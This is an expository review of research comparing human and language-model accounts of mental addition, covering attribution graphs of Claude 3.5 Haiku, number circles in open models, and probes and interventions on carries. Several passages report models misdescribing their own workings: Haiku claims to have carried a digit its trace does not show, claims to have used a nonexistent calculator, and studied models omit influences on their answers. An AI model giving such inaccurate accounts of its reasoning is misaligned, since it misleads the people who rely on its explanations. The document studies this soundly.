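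The split effect has at least two other possible explanations. A person working from left to right knows after the first step that the answer is between 80 and 98, and can reject 135 without any separate sense of size. Or people might always finish the exact calculation and then compare 95 with the answer shown. Numbers are easier to distinguish when they are further apart, so that comparison alone would be quicker for 135 than for 96. *Give or Take* (Ayala-Cuesta, Castro and Macizo, 2025) relied on this effect of distance when it asked students to choose between two answers to each problem. For 61 + 5, it counted a choice between 66 and 64 as hard and one between 66 and 62 as easy.

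Carrying could help distinguish these explanations. If people reject 135 before they finish calculating, they should reject it about as fast for 36 + 59, which needs a carry, as for 36 + 52, which doesn't. If they always calculate first, the carry should slow them down even when the answer shown is far off. Widaman and colleagues' data cannot settle this, because the researchers deliberately left out far-off answers as untypical of everyday addition.

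Eye movements provide some evidence that exact calculation starts early. Goettfried and Zamarian describe an experiment in which people checked answers to sums such as 18 + 27, which requires a carry, and 13 + 32, which has the same total but doesn't. People looked longer at the units on carry problems, even on their first look. The researchers concluded that people added the units exactly, rather than estimating, to find out whether they needed to carry. This doesn't rule out a rough check later, when people compared their result with the answer shown.

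It is unclear whether people mention such a check when they explain how they solved a sum. The experiments that collected reports on two-digit addition and subtraction required people to produce the answer themselves, so there were no far-off answers to reject. Widaman and colleagues showed people wrong answers but did not collect reports.

The closest evidence comes from multiplication problems that ask only for an estimate. In one task, students judged whether the answer to a problem such as 37 × 54 was smaller or larger than a reference number such as 3,900. The two methods they commonly reported were rounding the numbers and multiplying them, which was generally more accurate, and relying on a sense of how large the answer should be, which was faster. Many students reported using more than one method.

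Eye movements also supported this distinction. People who rounded and multiplied looked longer at the numbers to be multiplied than at the reference number, while those who relied on a sense of size looked at both for about the same time. People can therefore report a rough judgement of size when the task calls for one. They may be less likely to mention it after an exact sum, where "I added the units and carried the one" already seems to explain the answer.

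## Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36+59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, also described carrying when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports this explanation with a trace of the model's internal computation, in which no step looked like carrying.

Unlike psychologists, researchers with full access to a language model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, but they still have to work out what those numbers mean.

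### Features, graphs and interventions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words or numbers. To choose the next token, it passes the text through a fixed series of layers, which contain simple units called neurons. One neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so listing the active neurons seldom explains a calculation. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

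*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes how the researchers found features by training a simplified copy of the model. The copy has 30 million features in place of the model's neurons, and on average about 235 of them are active on each token. The researchers reuse the original model's attention, which moves information from one part of the text to another, without explaining how it works. The copy is also inexact, so for each prompt (the text given to the model) they add corrections that make its output match the original's, but they cannot interpret these corrections.

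An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. The researchers start from the token the model produced and work backwards, calculating how much each feature contributed. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections, so they remove the weakest ones and group similar features by hand.

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues test it with interventions, in which they change the activity of some features in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas connect Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

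### A rough total and a last digit

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95 without writing out any steps. In the graph, one pathway estimates the approximate sum while another finds its last digit.

| Pathway | Features, in order |
|---|---|
| Rough total | "add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60", then "the sum is near 92" |
| Last digit | "add something ending in 9", then "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", then "the sum ends in 5" |

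Each pathway makes some answers more likely, and both support 95. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. It is 3 away, while the next closest, 85, is 7 away. If the model chose the nearest number with the right ending, any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95.

The model can get the first digit right without carrying because it estimates the sum from the approximate size of the whole numbers. An estimate near 92 already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9, which someone adding the 3 and the 5 separately would have to remember to carry.

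Ameisen and colleagues count three pathways, because they divide the estimate into one of low precision and one of moderate precision. They also explain why the model needs a stored entry for "6 plus 9" and cannot go straight from the two digits to their sum. A feature becomes active when its total input exceeds a threshold. If the two numbers a and b contribute separately, that input is

input(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

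where u and v are the contributions of the first and second number. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose a feature responded to every pair that makes 5. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both exceed the threshold, so at least one of the inputs on the right would have to exceed it too. The feature would then respond wrongly to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To avoid this, the model needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations, much like the entries in a memorised addition table.

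To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a grid, called an operand plot, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, since 40 + 52 and 60 + 32 have the same total. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as regularly spaced dots.

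The plots helped the researchers correct some of their mistakes. They had at first concluded from examples in ordinary text that the "6 plus 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5. The sum 27 + 38 distinguishes the two possibilities, because it ends in 5 but contains neither a 6 nor a 9. A plot completely describes a feature of the copy for numbers below 100, which is rarely possible for features that respond to words or ideas.

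### What happened when the researchers changed the features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| The last digit of 36 | The model answers 98 |
| The last digit of 59 | The model answers 91 |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
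| "The sum ends in 95" | Likely answers spread over a wider range |
| The rough sizes of 36 and 59 | The estimate weakens but the last-digit pathway does not |

The researchers could disturb one pathway without much affecting the other. When they reversed the features for either last digit, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the estimate of the sum and left the last-digit pathway mostly intact. A model that worked only column by column would not need an estimate of the total, so this is good evidence that the estimate contributes to the answer.

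The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

A test on a different task gave a cleaner result. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature has the same function even when the task isn't written as a sum.

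None of these answers alone rules out carrying. Someone who misread 36 as 39 and then carried correctly would also get 98, and someone who misread the volume number as 39 would get 1998. A more decisive test would replace "6 plus 9" with a pair that needs no carry, such as "1 plus 2". The model should then answer 93 if it combines a last digit with an estimate near 92, but 83 if it carries, because 1 plus 2 leaves no ten to carry.

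The interventions also have technical limits. The researchers changed several features together, kept the model's attention fixed, and typically reported the range of layers in which a change had the largest effect. They checked that the main pathways matter to the answer, but did not check every connection in the graph.

### The explanation beside the graph

In a separate conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95.

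| Part of the explanation | Closest match in the graph |
|---|---|
| Added the ones, 6 + 9 = 15 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9", leading to "the sum ends in 5" |
| Carried the 1 | None |
| Added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | None. The first digit comes from the rough total |
| Not mentioned | "The sum is near 92" |

The first part of Haiku's account is nearly right. Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku, like many people, has memorised the addition table for single digits. But a person who remembers that 6 + 9 = 15 can carry the ten, while the feature in the graph gives only the last digit.

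*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats the explanation as incomplete because the model left out its stored combinations of approximate numbers. This reading is lenient because, if the graph is right, the model also described two steps it had not taken. In Russo and colleagues' terms for people's reports, it made errors of commission as well as an error of omission.

The model's account is still more accurate than a random guess, because it gives the right pair of digits for the ones place. However, anyone who knew the school method and saw the problem could have written the same explanation, so this partial match is no evidence that the model observed its own computation.

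### How far the evidence goes

The published evidence is one exchange about one sum. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how often the model describes carrying, or whether it ever mentions an estimate. One exchange is too little evidence to judge the model's reports, just as a psychologist would not judge a child's reports from a single trial.

But the explanation and the trace concern the same answer, which is rare in research on people. Mistry and colleagues, for instance, had to compare children's reports with estimates from other trials. A trace of a single answer also avoids an objection that Smith and Miller raised in 1978 to Nisbett and Wilson's work, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, and such effects cannot show what any one person was able to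 observe.

Haiku might have used shortcuts for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" but carried the 1 when someone asked the question in conversation. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the conversation, working backwards from the 95, and found the same set of features. They did not make a graph for the words of the explanation, so it is unknown what led the model to write that it had carried the 1.

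The model may have worked through the sum again while explaining it, calculating the 15 and the 9 as it wrote "6+9=15" and "3+5+1=9". Russo and colleagues suspected that their students did something similar when they saw the problem again during their reports. The model would then have carried out the steps it described, but only after giving its answer.

Showing that Haiku does not carry is harder than showing that it uses the two pathways. An intervention can confirm that a feature matters, but the method may miss a feature that exists. The copy might not have a feature for the carry, the researchers might have removed it with the weaker connections, or it might depend on attention, which the graph does not explain. Researchers have also found information about carries inside other language models, so Haiku may contain some too.

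Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. Addition is unusually easy to check because the plots cover every sum in the range, and other researchers have found similar parallel shortcuts in other models. The one-in-four rate is therefore not the chance that the graph for 36 + 59 is right. The low rate is a bigger problem for checking a model's explanations routinely, since most prompts would yield no clear trace to compare them with.

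*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) calls the results suggestive but not definitive evidence about the algorithms that large models use. That seems fair for the claim that Haiku does not carry the 1. The evidence that it uses an estimate is stronger, because the interventions support it directly.

The method can also confirm what a model writes. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote out its working, and the graph showed that it had indeed used the square root of 64. So tracing does not always find a mismatch like the one for 36 + 59. When Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

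### Why the model might describe carrying

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Training also produced the features that give correct sums, but nothing forced the explanations to match those features. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in this case.

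A reader commenting on *skepticism about introspection in llms* makes a similar argument. The internet contains many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model trained on it learns to predict what a person would say after introspecting, which is different from learning to introspect. Nisbett and Wilson said something close to this about people.

The wording of the question may partly explain Haiku's answer. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants a justification that the class can follow, and the model's explanation would serve well because it is short, correct and easy to check. Siegler and Stern's second graders may have misunderstood their question in a similar way. If Haiku answered as though someone had asked how to do such sums, its explanation is still false as a strategy report, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could have reported.

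Researchers could test this by asking the model in one conversation how people usually add 36 and 59, and in another what it computed before it wrote 95. If the answers were the same over many sums, the model probably would not be distinguishing its own method from the usual one. Asking directly whether it had estimated the total would be less useful, because that is the kind of leading question Ericsson and Simon distrusted.

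A better test would change the method and see whether the explanation changes with it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal process it describes helped to cause it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, with four conditions:

- The report is accurate.
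- Changing the internal state would change the report.
- This influence stays inside the model, so the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The report comes from a representation of the internal state, and is not just a direct translation of that state into words.

Haiku's explanation at least partly fails the first condition, and the published exchange does not test the others. Suppose two versions of a model added equally well, but one carried digits internally and the other combined an estimate with a last digit. If both versions' explanations described carrying, the first version's would be correct only by coincidence.

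Haiku's exchange is easier to interpret than a person's would be, for two reasons. The model had already answered when it was asked about its method, and it had no reason to expect the question, so the question could not have changed the method. Also, when the model writes a later word, its attention can still draw on its internal activity at earlier points in the text, including the point where it produced 95. People's inaccurate reports are often blamed on forgetting, but that explanation does not apply here. The model may still not have learned to use that earlier activity when it explains itself.

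### What errors could reveal without response times

A language model's response time is weak evidence of its method. The model passes every token through the same series of layers, so it takes about as long to produce the answer to a hard sum as to an easy one. It takes longer if it writes out its steps, but the extra time mainly reflects the amount of text. Researchers therefore have to trace the model's internal computation to check its account, whereas in studies of people they can use response times.

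Errors are still useful, although the most obvious one, 85, is ambiguous. A model that carried but lost the ten would give that answer, and so would a model that combined the correct last digit with a rough estimate of 88, because 85 is the closest number ending in 5. An answer of 105 would be stronger evidence of estimation, because an estimate of 103 would produce it, whereas a model that carried would have to add a ten too many. It would still not be conclusive, since *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets digits that are one too high as the result of invented carries.

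Sums without a carry would provide a better test. Since 36 + 52 has no carry, an answer of 78 could come from an estimate that was too low, but not from a dropped carry. If a model made errors of exactly ten about as often on these sums as on sums with a carry, that would support the rough-estimate explanation. Haiku rarely gets such small sums wrong, though, so researchers would probably have to cause the errors with interventions.

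### Self-descriptions checked on many problems

No published study appears to have compared a model's explanations of how it solved many different sums with traces of the same sums. Dalton tested a model on additions of up to six digits, but examined the working it wrote before its answer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 multiplications, each chosen to suit one of three methods, and inferred which method the model preferred from how well the model predicted each method's written steps. This avoids relying on self-reports, but a model may predict one method's written steps well and still use another method internally.

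Outside arithmetic, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) comes closest to the design of the Haiku exchange. Four models answered multiple-choice questions that each included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then explained their answers in a separate turn. The sentence made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet three of the models attributed their answer to the sentence in at most 1.8% of explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%. This is much stronger evidence that models leave out what influenced them than a single exchange is, because the study used many questions and the researchers controlled the influence. It does not show that models invent steps, as Haiku seems to have done with the carry.

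*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that leading models also usually fail to mention when a user's suggestion has changed their answer. A model that had learned to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning was still no better than chance at acknowledging it in its final answer.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model made predictions for 20 small datasets and stated the rule it had used. The stated rule did not fit the data in 14 of them. This tests whether the rule was correct, not whether the model followed it, so a model that truthfully reported using a bad rule would also fail.

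Models can do better when researchers give them a method that they could not have read about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. One character always chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

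score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and each w is its weight, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100. They showed the models 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from versions of the models that had not learned the preferences correlated with the same estimated weights at only .10 and −.01, so general knowledge about flats and refrigerators cannot explain the result.

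Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to about .75, close to the highest researchers have found for people (about .80). Training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not given them, from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini.

Anybody could guess Haiku's account of carrying the 1 from knowing how people add, but nobody could guess the random weights in this experiment from knowing how people usually choose. Still, a correlation of .5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in the reported weights unexplained. The experiment also did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose in a certain way may have taught them to describe themselves accordingly, without inspecting how they made a particular choice.

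Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, checked self-descriptions directly against internal activity. In one task, a model had to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another prompt. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in 5% of cases, and a trained copy did so in 64%. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 54% after training on the same task.

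The trained copy's advantage suggests that models have some special access to their own workings, but similarity alone may explain it. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 after training at describing what activates its own features, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77 at describing those same features.

The method that Li and colleagues used on other tasks could be adapted to arithmetic. Researchers could train a model on correct descriptions of how it solves some sums, then see whether it mentions its estimate when it describes how it solved new ones. The new sums would need to be ones that the model solves in different ways, including some whose answers it has memorised. Otherwise, the model could pass the test by learning to say "I estimated the total and found the last digit" after every addition, just as Haiku may have learned to say that it carried the 1.

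## Carrying in other language models, internally and in writing

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity, but researchers have also studied addition in open models, which anyone can download. Several of these seem to combine an imprecise total with an exact last digit, much as Haiku does. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether a sum needs a carry, but they have not shown that any large language model uses this information to add. When a model works out a sum in writing, the carries it writes down do seem to affect its answer.

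### Numbers as positions on circles

A clock face adds without carrying. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Many language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles of this kind, but with 2, 5, 10 or 100 positions instead of 12. The number of positions is the circle's period. On a circle with period T, a number n lies at

angle = 360° × n / T

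and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The table shows 6 + 8 on four circles. The first three rows follow an example in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article by a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any even number |
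| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 114, 214, … |

On the circle of period 10, 6 lies at 216° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, or position 4. A person using the school method would carry a ten here, but a full turn doesn't change the position on the circle. The tens digit comes from the circle of period 100, where the same sum reaches 14 without completing a turn.

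The circle of period 100 gives each whole number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, and on the circle of period 2 they lie on opposite sides. Goodfire considers the purpose of the smaller circles an open question, but suggests that they make up for the imprecision of the large one. If so, a model could combine "about 14" with "ends in 4", as Haiku combined "near 92" with "ends in 5".

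### The Clock method

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such circles in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. Their internal activity for a number combined circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a part that changed steadily as the number grew. Going round a circle while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by turning these helices like the hands of a clock, a method known as the Clock from earlier research on small networks.

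"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" works out the steps in most detail for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The model first represents each number as a separate helix. Attention then copies both helices to the last position in the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed. They then replaced its internal activity for that number with the activity the helix predicted for the original number. If the helix captures what the model uses, the model should move back towards the original answer. Inserting the activity recorded for the original number raised that answer's score by 8.34 on the model's internal scale, and inserting the helix's prediction raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A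 smooth curve without circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work, so the helix's success is not just a result of being flexible enough to fit anything.

This is strong evidence that the models use circles to represent numbers, but the evidence that they add by the Clock method is weaker. A model stores a position on a circle as a pair of coordinates, so it cannot simply add the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it uses identities such as

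cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

where x and y are the two angles. For 6 + 8 on the circle of period 10, the right-hand side is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), or about −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. But they could not find this calculation inside the model. Small networks have also learned a different way of combining circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

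### The same circles for months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's article, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 18. They identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. The model uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

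Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying internal activity from one question to another. When they copied activity from sums such as 6 + 8 into questions about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied activity from questions about months into unrelated sums, the model never gave a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted total, such as 14 for six months after August, or that total plus 100.

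The extra 100 fits the circles well, because 100 is a whole number of turns on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them. But a model that stored each digit separately might make the same mistake if the copied activity contained no hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds when it works with months, because it never needs them.

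Goodfire's researchers also moved the sum to new positions on the circles, and the model's answers changed as predicted, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they are enough to do so at their usual size. Goodfire calls its account incomplete for this reason.

Llama's explanation of the month problems could also sound natural and be false. Many people would count through September, October and so on, and Llama could easily say it did the same without having counted.

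Circles explain much less in at least one newer model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that can read sums as text or in images. They found that swapping one part of its internal activity between two sums also swapped the answers. The portion of this activity that best matched circles had 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

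Gemma also writes its answer one digit at a time, whereas Llama writes 95 as a single token. Gemma must therefore account for the extra ten from 6 + 9 before it writes the 9 that begins the answer to 36 + 59. It seems to work out the whole answer in advance. Juan and colleagues edited activity that has little effect on the digit being written, replacing one stored result with another that had the same first digit, such as 52 with 57. The model still wrote the 5, and in 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the new number. This does not show whether Gemma carried to get the result.

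### Looking for an internal carry

A model that used the school method would need to work out each column and pass a carry from one to the next. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models work out the columns separately. In Llama 3 8B and two other models, largely distinct groups of neurons controlled the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer.

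They showed this by copying the activity of one group from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 into 347 + 231 should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

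None of those sums needed a carry. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the units group's activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. The units now make 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer should be 582 if the units group passes on a carry and 572 if it does not. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. Swapping the tens group gave the same pattern, with answers like 528 gaining more probability than answers like 628.

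Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere, but their test could not have found that mechanism. They chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so they may have missed neurons that respond to carries. The rest of the model was also still processing 347 + 231, which has no carry, so any separate part that detects carries would have detected none.

The digit groups and the circles may be different descriptions of some of the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the units group that responds to even answers, as a circle of period 2 would. A neuron in the hundreds group responds to answers from 900 to 999, so it indicates the total only roughly.

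Results from probes look more like evidence of carrying. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as a carry, from a model's internal activity. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it added three-digit numbers. From about layer 14, the probes became steadily better at detecting whether each column produced a carry. By layer 19 they were right almost every time, compared with half the time for guessing.

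But by layer 19, Yan's probes could also read the sum almost perfectly. The carry may be readable only because it is closely related to something else the model has worked out. Suppose a model has a feature for each of the 100 pairs of last digits, like Haiku's "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and uses these features only to find the last digit of the answer. Of these pairs, 45 add up to ten or more. A probe could detect every carry from the units by checking whether one of those 45 features was active, even though the model never used a carry. Similarly, anyone who sees 36 + 59 can tell that it needs a carry without knowing how another person solved it.

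Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a carry. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included one in a set of standard tests for methods of examining models. They searched for activity that might represent the carry and copied it from one sum to another. If they remove the carry from 17 + 25 = 42, the answer should become 32. The same answer could also appear if they had accidentally copied the tens digit of the other sum's answer. This example shows how the choice of sums can separate the two possibilities:

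| Sum that supplies the activity | New answer to 17 + 25 if the carry is copied | New answer if the tens digit is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 11 + 21 = 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

Mueller and colleagues found activity in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B that looked like a carry but probably represented the tens digit. Their matched pairs, like 17 + 25 and 11 + 21, cannot distinguish the two, and swapping the activity between problems failed completely when the pairs were random. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases in Llama, while the results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot find.

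Neural networks can learn to represent carries if their training encourages it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that learned to multiply using answers with a space before each digit. At each space, the network represented the carry into the next digit. The paper points out that the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically.

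### Carries that a model writes down

A model that writes out its steps can keep a carry in the text, where researchers can read and change it. Dalton compared internal and written carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published versions from successive training stages. The early version had learned from example answers, the middle version had also learned which of two answers people or other models would prefer, and the final version had also received rewards for correct answers.

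Dalton gave each version 384 sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The model solved each sum once when told to give only the answer and once when told to work step by step. The table includes only sums for which a version finished both responses.

| Version | Sums compared | Correct without written working | Correct with written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Middle | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
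| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's improvement was statistically reliable, but it was not reliably larger than the early version's. The versions also cannot be compared directly from the table, because the final version left about half of the six-digit sums unfinished, and those it finished were easier. Each version got at least 97% of two-digit sums right overall, so written working can make little difference to accuracy on a sum as short as 36 + 59.

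Probes detected carries much less clearly in Olmo than in Llama. At the end of the question, they correctly identified whether a carry entered a column in 71% of cases in the early version of Olmo and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, they did little or no better than that baseline. However, a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. The probes also failed to identify the digits of the answer at the end of the question, although the model could often have answered correctly at that point.

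Dalton next tried to change the carry internally. In 2,417 + 3,325 = 5,742, for example, the units make 12, so removing the carry should change only the tens digit, giving 5,732. On 64 test pairs, swapping the activity that seemed to represent the carry produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the early version and 12.5% in the final one. A simpler method, which copied all the activity over a short stretch of text, never produced it.

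These failures do not prove that Olmo lacks an internal carry. Dalton notes that the model might spread it over many places or store it in a form that the methods miss. The model was also continuing written working that already stated the carry, so even after a successful swap, it could have read the original carry from the text again.

Olmo's accuracy is some further evidence against an internal version of the school method. That method finds the units first, so a model that used it should have no trouble writing its answer from right to left. But when Dalton asked for answers in that order, using a separate set of sums, the final version got 56.9% right, compared with 85.9% in the usual order. The early version got 22.7% right, compared with 81.6%. Models seldom see numbers written backwards, so unfamiliarity may explain much of the difference.

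Olmo's accuracy also did not fall steadily as the number of carries increased. All three versions did best on sums with a carry in every column, getting 97% to 100% right. But the test included special cases such as 9,999 + 1, which the model had seen in training, so this result is weak evidence about how it solves ordinary sums.

### Whether the written carry affects the answer

Dalton tested the written carries by preventing the model from attending to particular statements in its working. In the middle and final versions, blocking a statement that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the model's later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen text. The effect was smaller in the early version. Blocking statements that only repeated the question had little effect on any version.

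Those measurements used working that the model had already written. Dalton also let the model write new continuations with the block still in place. Blocking only the statement that used the carry did little more harm than blocking other text, perhaps because the preceding statement also mentioned the carry. The final version answered 53.6% of sums correctly when Dalton blocked both statements, 78.6% when he blocked a random pair, and 92.9% when he blocked nothing.

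The written carries therefore seem to matter, but it is less clear that training made them matter more. The early version's accuracy also fell, from 92.9% to 57.1%, when it could not attend to the two carry statements. Blocking a random pair lowered it only to 89.3%. Blocking the carry statements also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry may explain only part of the drop.

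Dalton got a clearer result by giving the model faulty working. He used ten sums that both the early and final versions could answer correctly without working, but that the early version had got wrong when it wrote out its working. When he supplied this working, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version on seven. The text could therefore override an answer the model would otherwise have got right, but the model may have copied the result from the text without using the carries in it.

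Unfinished working had an even larger effect. On 100 sums of two- and four-digit numbers, the early and final versions got 99% and 98% right without any working. When Dalton supplied the first two-thirds of the written working and then asked for the answer, they got 17% to 22% right. With complete working, they got 89% to 96% right. Partial working evidently makes it hard for the model to give an answer it could have given at once.

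### Written working and thinking aloud

When Olmo writes "carry the 1" before its answer, those words can help produce the answer. Haiku's explanation could not have helped because it came after the answer.

The difference resembles the one between concurrent and retrospective reports in people, except that a person giving a concurrent report could usually do the same calculation silently. Someone adding 36 and 59 aloud keeps the carry in memory whether or not they mention it, and speaking can interfere with the calculation, as it did for the students Russo and colleagues tested.

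A language model can use its own text as a memory, so its written working is more like doing a sum on paper than thinking aloud. A person who relies on the small 1 written above the tens column might answer 85 instead of 95 if someone erased it. Blocking Olmo's attention to its carry statements similarly tests whether it relies on them.

Written working leaves out part of the calculation even when it affects the answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", the text may show which intermediate results it used, but not how it got 15 from 6 and 9. It may have used circles or a memorised pair of digits. People who say "six and nine is fifteen" as they add leave out the same step. A model may also write correct working that has no effect on its answer, especially for a sum as easy as 36 + 59. To test whether the working matters, researchers have to change or block the text and see whether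 the answer changes.
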